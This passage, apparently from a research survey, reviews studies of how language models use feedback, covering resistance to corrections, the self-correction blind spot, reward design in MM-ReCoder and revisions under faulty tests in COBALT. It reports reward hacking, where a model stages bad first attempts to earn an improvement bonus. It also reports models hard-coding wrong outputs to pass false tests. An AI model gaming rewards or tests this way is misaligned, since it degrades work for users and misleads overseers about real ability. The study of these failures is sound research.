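| Task | Claude 3.7, advice not used | Claude 3.7, poor feedback | With thinking, advice not used | With thinking, poor feedback |
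|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 25.0 | 71.7 | 28.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 30.8 |

Two people labelled 50 errors from each task, and o4-mini agreed with them 96% of the time, but these percentages probably overstate how much advice the models ignored. Some rest on very few cases. Six failures out of seven, for example, would give 85.7%. The label also covers a model that tries to follow the advice and can't. The instructions to o4-mini included a category for problems beyond the solver's ability, but the published results don't show how many failures fell into it.

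One of the published examples of resistance is also doubtful. It is an MMLU question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's work. The critic praised part of this reasoning and hinted at "a specific cereal", but never plainly ruled out wheat. Scout chose wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the answer key may be wrong.

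### What predicts resistance

Confidence turned out to be the best predictor. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 new answers after the solver had read the feedback, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the *semantic entropy*

*H* = −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*), summed over the groups *C*

where *P*(*C*) is the probability of a group. If all 50 answers agree, *H* is 0. If the samples divide evenly between two answers, it is log 2, or about 0.69. They then compared *H* with the share of initial errors that the solver eventually fixed:

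(final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy)

This share rose from near zero at low entropy to between 0.4 and 0.8 at high entropy, so confident answers rarely changed. The finding is partly circular, because a solver that still gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading the advice is already resisting it. Low entropy describes that behaviour more than it explains it.

The evidence did not support three other explanations for this resistance. On PopQA, Llama 3.3's resistance did not consistently rise or fall with a question's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views for its subject and answer. The number of reasoning steps a problem needs barely correlated with resistance. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the failures were not due to certain questions being hard to correct for every model. More than 95% of the time, solvers wrote that they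 understood the feedback, and they wrote just as often that they would update their beliefs, but they then failed to make the correction.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to force more variety. Raising the sampling temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but hardly improved accuracy. They then drew 25 answers per round, discarded any that the solver had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. Scout and Maverick improved but stayed below the ceiling. On GPQA, a question could remain unsolved after ten rounds of this method only if all 25 samples repeatedly gave options already ruled out or no readable answer, so the models had almost stopped giving the correct option on those questions.

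Copying may be part of the reason. In *Feedback That Backfires*, the log-probability of a failed tool call rose by 17.38 nats once the call and its error message were in the transcript. This made the call about 35 million times more likely, though its starting probability was near zero. The models in that study were small, so copying may matter less in the models Jiang and colleagues tested.

If models fail to use feedback because they copy their earlier wrong answers, removing the wrong text should help. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) has the user edit the model's earlier answer instead of commenting on it in a new turn. On logic-grid puzzles with feedback on every wrong cell, models needed far fewer turns to reach correct solutions this way.

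### Training against friction

Jiang and colleagues suggested SFT or RL as the next step but lacked the computing power to try either on models this large. Klissarov and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after test. They found that leading models struggled to use corrective feedback on hard reasoning problems. Training a smaller model on conversations with a teacher then raised its multi-turn score nearly to that of a model about ten times its size.

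They didn't estimate a ceiling, so it is unclear how much of the friction this training removed. Their trained model was also more likely to try something new, which would reduce repetition even if it understood the advice no better. A useful follow-up would rerun the ten-round experiment on one model before and after training, with a control that is told only that its answer is wrong.

Li and colleagues gave models already trained with MulFeRL one extra round of feedback at test time and varied the kind of feedback. Full critiques produced the best revisions and false verdicts made the answers worse, so the trained models were responding to the content of the feedback.

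### The self-correction blind spot

Feedback Friction involves advice from outside the model. Tsui describes a different problem, a blind spot in which a model fails to correct an error in its own response that it would correct in a user's message. In his simplest example, the user asks for 1 + 1, Tsui starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3," and the model ends its turn without correcting it. When the same sentence appears in the user's message, the model corrects the answer to 2.

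The 64.5% average comes from three sets of planted errors: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions, and 448 solutions containing real mistakes made by language models. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. On problems outside mathematics, such as logical deduction and tracking objects, the average was 62.8%.

This can't be what causes friction. Jiang and colleagues put the solver's earlier attempts in the prompt, and in a dialogue version they assigned those attempts to the user. Both layouts placed the errors where Tsui's models were good at correcting them, and the results were almost the same.

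After Tsui's fine-tuning on reasoning examples, the blind spot of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97.1% to 34.7% on school mathematics and from 88.9% to 21.2% on the set of real model mistakes. But the blind spot is a ratio, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the model corrects errors well. On the real mistakes, the fine-tuned model reached the right answer in only 23.2% of cases when the error was in its own text and 29.5% when it was in the user's.

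Part of the ability to correct errors seems to be present without any new training. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without a reasoning stage, recovered from errors in its own text 11.7% of the time without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" when reasoning was off raised the rate to 86.8%.

Tsui also looked for a mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He computed the average difference in activations between errors in the model's own text and identical errors in the user's message. Subtracting this difference as the model processed its own error made it correct the error more often, while a random change of the same size mostly had no effect. The difference was computed from school mathematics problems, but subtracting it also worked on the other two sets. "Wait" barely shifted the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way. This is good causal evidence,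 though only for planted errors in two fairly small models.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical theory instead. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state, which grows or fades as the model writes more tokens. A matrix *F* describes the combined effect of all the steps, and its spectral radius *ρ* (the size of its largest eigenvalue) determines whether the disturbance grows. They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when *ρ* ≥ 1, and that a word such as "Wait" restores correction when the strength of its effect, *κ*, exceeds

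*κ*\* = (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

The theory fails where it is most needed, when *ρ* is 1 or more. There *κ*\* is zero or negative, so any word at all should work, and Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call the threshold vacuous. To reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait", they use *ρ* = 0.95, where by their own account there is no blind spot to remove. They also derive in their proof that *κ* must be below the threshold, but then conclude that it must be above it.

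The experiments don't support the theory. Petrova and Vejsiu report a 64.5% blind spot across four language models before any intervention, the same figure as Tsui's average for 14 models, but their figures for the four individual models average only 35.7%. Tsui's measurements are reliable enough to build on, but this explanation of them is at best a conjecture.

### What user feedback adds

Real users don't have an answer key, and their comments are often short or vague. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether such comments still help. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised responses with and without the user's comment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether each revision had resolved the issue. The figures are the percentages of revisions that did.

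| Data and model | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26 | 53 |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 80.8 |

The first two rows describe 1,000 cases from ShareLM, a collection of people's conversations with language models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question, so a request to make a pasta recipe vegan would not count. For the other two rows, a model planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, in four versions each, and also wrote the user's comment. In one case it removed the condition from a database command, so the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones.

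The gains on real conversations are more interesting than those on planted errors, but less reliable. On a small sample, the judge's agreement with human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on planted errors. The judge also checks whether a revision addresses the user's comment, which favours the version written with access to the comment, even if the user was mistaken.

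The planted errors show friction more clearly because the comments stated the fix. Gemini, the larger model, still failed to correct 4.4% of these errors and Qwen 19.2%, so Gemini showed little friction when a user spelled out a simple correction. Less explicit comments helped less, with Qwen gaining about 32 points when the comment gave the fix, 17 when it only identified the problem, and 10 when it only said that the answer was wrong.

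Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who didn't train any models, took the cases where only the revision written with the comment had fixed the problem and asked the judge which of the two revisions was better overall. With planted errors, it chose the corrected version 54.6% of the time for Gemini and 80.8% for Qwen. In real conversations, it did so in only 34% and 54% of cases, although the weak agreement with annotators makes these two figures less certain. The judge seemed to give more weight to better style than to a corrected fact. Using such a judge to provide the reward could therefore train a model to ignore its users' corrections.

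## MM-ReCoder and faulty tests: staged errors and wrong feedback

A badly designed reward can make a model look much better at correcting itself than it is. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *MM-ReCoder* while training a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce charts. The model sees a picture of a chart and writes Python code to draw it. Software runs the code and returns the resulting picture or an error message, and the model revises its code.

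Existing models scored higher on the second attempt mostly because more of their programs ran. On ChartMimic, a benchmark of such charts, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose by 1.5 points while the share of its programs that ran rose by 10.7 points. On the charts it drew successfully both times, its score fell by about 1 point. Tang and colleagues wanted a model that could also improve a chart whose code already worked.

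### A bonus that rewarded bad first attempts

Each attempt earns a reward between 0 and 1. To compare training schemes, Tang and colleagues based this reward mainly on how well the chart's type, layout, text and colours matched the original. The reward for a whole exchange is

*R* = *R*₂ + *γ* · *R*₁ + *η* · *B*

where *B* is 1 if the second attempt scores higher than the first, by any amount, and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns *R* into a single advantage that applies to both attempts.

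The table gives average ChartMimic scores out of 100, the percentage of charts that improved on revision, and the percentage of revisions that repeated the first program.

| Training | First score | Second score | Improved | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (*γ* = 0, *η* = 0) | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 46.9 |
| *γ* = 0, *η* = 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 0.3 |
| *γ* = 0, *η* = 0.5 | 72.5 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 0.0 |
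| *γ* = 0.5, *η* = 0.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2 | 55.6 |
| *γ* = 1, *η* = 0.1 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Half single attempts, half revisions | 82.7 | 83.4 | 2.7 | 63.0 |
| Shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Shared first attempt, then joint training | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1 | 21.6 |

With a bonus of only 0.1, the model learned to write poor first programs and then repair them. The share of first programs that ran fell from 91.8% to 64.5%. The gain between attempts grew from 2.1 points to 17.6, but the second score was only 0.4 points higher than without the bonus. This model would look like the best self-corrector in the table if judged by gain alone.

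Giving some weight to the first attempt stopped the staged errors, but the model then stopped making corrections. At *γ* = 0.5 it repeated more than half of its programs. At *γ* = 1 it rarely copied a program exactly, but its edits improved only 1.4% of charts.

### When failing first pays

Other methods reward the size of the improvement instead of paying a fixed bonus. Suppose the total reward is

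*w* · *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *α* · (*r*₂ − *r*₁) = (*w* − *α*) · *r*₁ + (1 + *α*) · *r*₂

If *α* is larger than *w*, the coefficient on the first attempt is negative, so a worse first attempt raises the total as long as the second attempt's score doesn't fall too much. With *w* = 1 and *α* = 2, the coefficients are −1 and 3. A model that is right on 60% of problems at first and 65% after revision has an expected total of −0.60 + 1.95 = 1.35. A model that always fails first and then gets 60% right has an expected total of 1.80. Its total would be higher than the first model's with any second-attempt accuracy above 45%.

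This incentive affects the first attempt only if training credits that attempt with the later reward. SCoRe's progress bonus has *α* = 10 and *w* = 1, which would make the coefficient −9. But Kumar and colleagues credit each attempt only with its own reward, so the bonus doesn't affect the first attempt. KL penalties also keep the first attempt close to the starting model's, but they are weak in Stage II, where the bonus applies, so the credit rule probably matters more.

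Kumar and colleagues' test with a discount of 0.8 and *α* = 1 credited the first attempt with later reward. Its return was *r*₁ + 0.8 · (2*r*₂ − *r*₁), or 0.2*r*₁ + 1.6*r*₂. The coefficient on *r*₁ is still positive, which fits their report that the model stopped revising but did not stage errors. With *α* = 10, the coefficient would have been −7. In CoCoS, where the reward covers the whole exchange, the coefficient is −0.5. When Cho and colleagues removed the separate weight on the first program, the coefficient became −1 and the first programs got worse.

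MM-ReCoder also credits both attempts with the whole reward, but its fixed bonus changes the condition. Lowering the first reward by *d* reduces the total by *γ* · *d* and can add a bonus of *η*, so it can raise the total whenever *d* is smaller than *η*/*γ*. With *γ* = 0, lowering the first reward doesn't reduce the total at all. With *γ* = 0.5 and *η* = 0.1, any drop of less than 0.2 can still raise it. For example, a model that scores 0.80 and then 0.85 receives 0.85 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 1.35, while one that scores 0.85 twice receives 1.275. The model trained with these values didn't learn this strategy, even though the reward encouraged it.

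Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing this exploit in their own codebase. Their method, Self-Disagreement, credits both answers with the whole reward. It doubles the credit for a right final answer when the first answer and the argument against it were both wrong. Leaving aside the reward for judging the argument, that case earns 2, the same as two right answers, so the model gains nothing by getting the first answer wrong. First-answer accuracy rose during training, from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B.

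### A shared first attempt, then joint training

Tang and colleagues removed the incentive by taking the first attempt out of the comparison. In the first RL stage, the model writes one program for each chart, receives the result and writes eight different revisions. GRPO compares the eight revisions and trains only on them. All eight start from the same program, so none can gain an advantage from a worse starting point. In the second stage, the model writes eight complete exchanges, and training covers both attempts, with a reward that depends only on the second (*γ* = 0 and *η* = 0).

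The order of the stages matters. When Tang and colleagues reversed them, the model repeated 46.7% of its programs and hardly improved any charts. Training on single attempts before joint training led to 58.4% repetition. After one pass through the data, mixing single attempts and revisions in one stage led to 63.0% repetition, the highest of any one-stage scheme.

MM-ReCoder traces the repetition to the starting model, whose revisions lowered the score of working charts on average, so repeating the first program was safer. The paper also suggests that the other schemes made the model's outputs less varied before it had learned to revise, which left it few revisions to learn from. This is close to Kumar and colleagues' account of behaviour collapse, but here the model could see its own chart.

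The final model, which was also trained on scores from a larger vision model, gained less from revision than readers might think from the table. Its score rose from 83.5 on the first attempt to 84.8 on the second and 86.5 on the fourth, while a version trained only on single attempts scored 84.3 with one program. Among charts whose code ran both times, revision improved 7.3% and made 4.5% worse. GPT-4o, with no special training, improved 22.4% and made 12.0% worse. All of these tests use charts, so they can't show whether the skill carries over to other kinds of code.

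### Tests with the wrong expected output

COBALT also gives a small bonus for improvement, equal to a tenth of the rise in the share of tests passed. The model can't get this bonus by staging errors, because the earlier programs come from stored exchanges. But Chen and colleagues found that their models had learned to rely on test results even when the tests were wrong.

To measure this, they took programming problems with four public tests and swapped the expected outputs of two of them. After each attempt, the model sees one public test that its program failed. A correct program fails only the two swapped tests, so all the feedback on it is false. The hidden tests, which guard against copied outputs in RLEF, remain correct and measure how much damage the revisions do.

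In one problem, the model had to write a function that decides whether a number is prime. A false test had already led it to treat 2 as not prime. The next false test gave "True" as the expected output for the input 0. The model added a special case that returns "True" for 0, with a comment saying that the feedback required it. The revised program passed this test but now gave wrong answers for both 0 and 2.

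The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all hidden tests on 184 altered problems. "Single-turn RL" means RL on first programs only, and training for the COBALT rows continues from that model.

| Model and training | First program | After one revision | After eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, as released | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
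| Single-turn RL | 43.4 | 41.0 | 40.6 |
| COBALT | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| COBALT with altered tests | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B, as released | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| Single-turn RL | 36.3 | 35.9 | 35.3 |
| COBALT | 40.3 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| COBALT with altered tests | 42.5 | 44.1 | 40.3 |

Faulty tests also hurt strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost 18 points over eight revisions, although it kept improving when the tests were correct. GPT-5's score rose and fell from turn to turn. The model tended to follow the latest message, so a correct test often undid the damage from a faulty one. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

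Chen and colleagues also counted the revisions that made a program pass a false test it had previously failed, while still passing every correct public test. GPT-5 made 879 such revisions and Claude made 698, in about a tenth of each model's exchanges. The researchers then had GPT-5 sort all these revisions by type, including its own. Some programs stored the false answer directly, some added a rule that happened to produce it, and others solved a different problem from the one in the question. The last type is probably the hardest for a user to notice, because the code can seem to follow a reasonable reading of the task.

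### What training on correct tests did

Training with COBALT on correct tests seems to have made models more likely to follow false ones. After single-turn RL, Qwen3-8B lost 2.8 points over eight revisions; after COBALT, it lost 5.5. For R1-Distill, the losses were 1.0 and 5.0. The number of changes that satisfied a false test rose from 229 in the released Qwen3-8B to 855 after both stages of training, and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill. About half of the 855 changes stored the false answer directly.

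Chen and colleagues attribute part of this behaviour to RL in general, but the table suggests a more specific cause, RL on revisions. Single-turn RL reduced the losses from 4.0 points to 2.8 for Qwen and from 5.2 to 1.0 for R1-Distill. However, the COBALT models had also trained for longer, and no version was given the same amount of extra single-turn training.

Chen and colleagues addressed this by including false tests in training. They took the stored exchanges, reran the last program on swapped tests and replaced the true result with the false one. The reward still depended on the correct tests, so the model received more reward when it ignored the false result. Qwen's changes fell from 855 to 85, and its score now rose over the eight revisions. R1-Distill improved less. Its changes fell from 196 to 119, and it still lost 2.2 points by the eighth revision.

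The models didn't simply learn to ignore feedback. With correct tests, final scores rose by 1.6 points for Qwen and 1.3 for R1-Distill on problems from the same source as the training data. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen lost 0.5 points and R1-Distill gained 1.1. But the faulty tests had the same flaw in training and evaluation, two swapped outputs, so the models may have learned to recognise that pattern. The experiment doesn't show whether they would also resist a test with a different mistake, or feedback from a user who misunderstands the problem.

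### Mistaken objections in words

Fairly direct evidence suggests that a model trained only on correct test results follows false ones too readily. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate this effect for written objections. In the social meta-learning experiments, the teacher objected only to wrong answers, but neither group tested the trained students with mistaken objections. SCoRe doesn't isolate the effect either, because its retry message comes after both right and wrong answers.

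A proper test would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with objections only to wrong answers and one with objections to right answers too. Comparing one model before and after training would not be enough, because models may become easier to talk out of right answers even without training on feedback. Abbasloo and Cheng had versions of Qwen3-8B argue against their own answers and counted how often they abandoned a right one. This happened on 10.3% of all questions before training, 13.9% after RL on single answers and 12.2% after SCoRe. The 10.3% figure varied by about 2 points between runs, so the increases are uncertain.

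The closest evidence comes from persuasion-balanced training, a 2025 method by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal that teaches a model to accept good arguments and resist bad ones. According to Abbasloo and Cheng, training a model to do only one of these made it overcorrect. The work mostly concerned short factual answers, so its findings may not apply to revising a long solution.

Abbasloo and Cheng designed Self-Disagreement around the same concern. The model argues against every answer, right or wrong, because a model that saw objections only to its wrong answers would never have to tell a good objection from a bad one. They didn't train such a model for comparison, but they did train one against a fixed complaint that named no specific fault. Its accuracy after a challenge rose by 2.7 points over nine benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for the full method.

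The full method had a larger downside against a wider set of 17 challengers than against Gemini 3.8 Flash alone. When Qwen3-8B was wrong and the challenger was right, the model ended on the right answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%.
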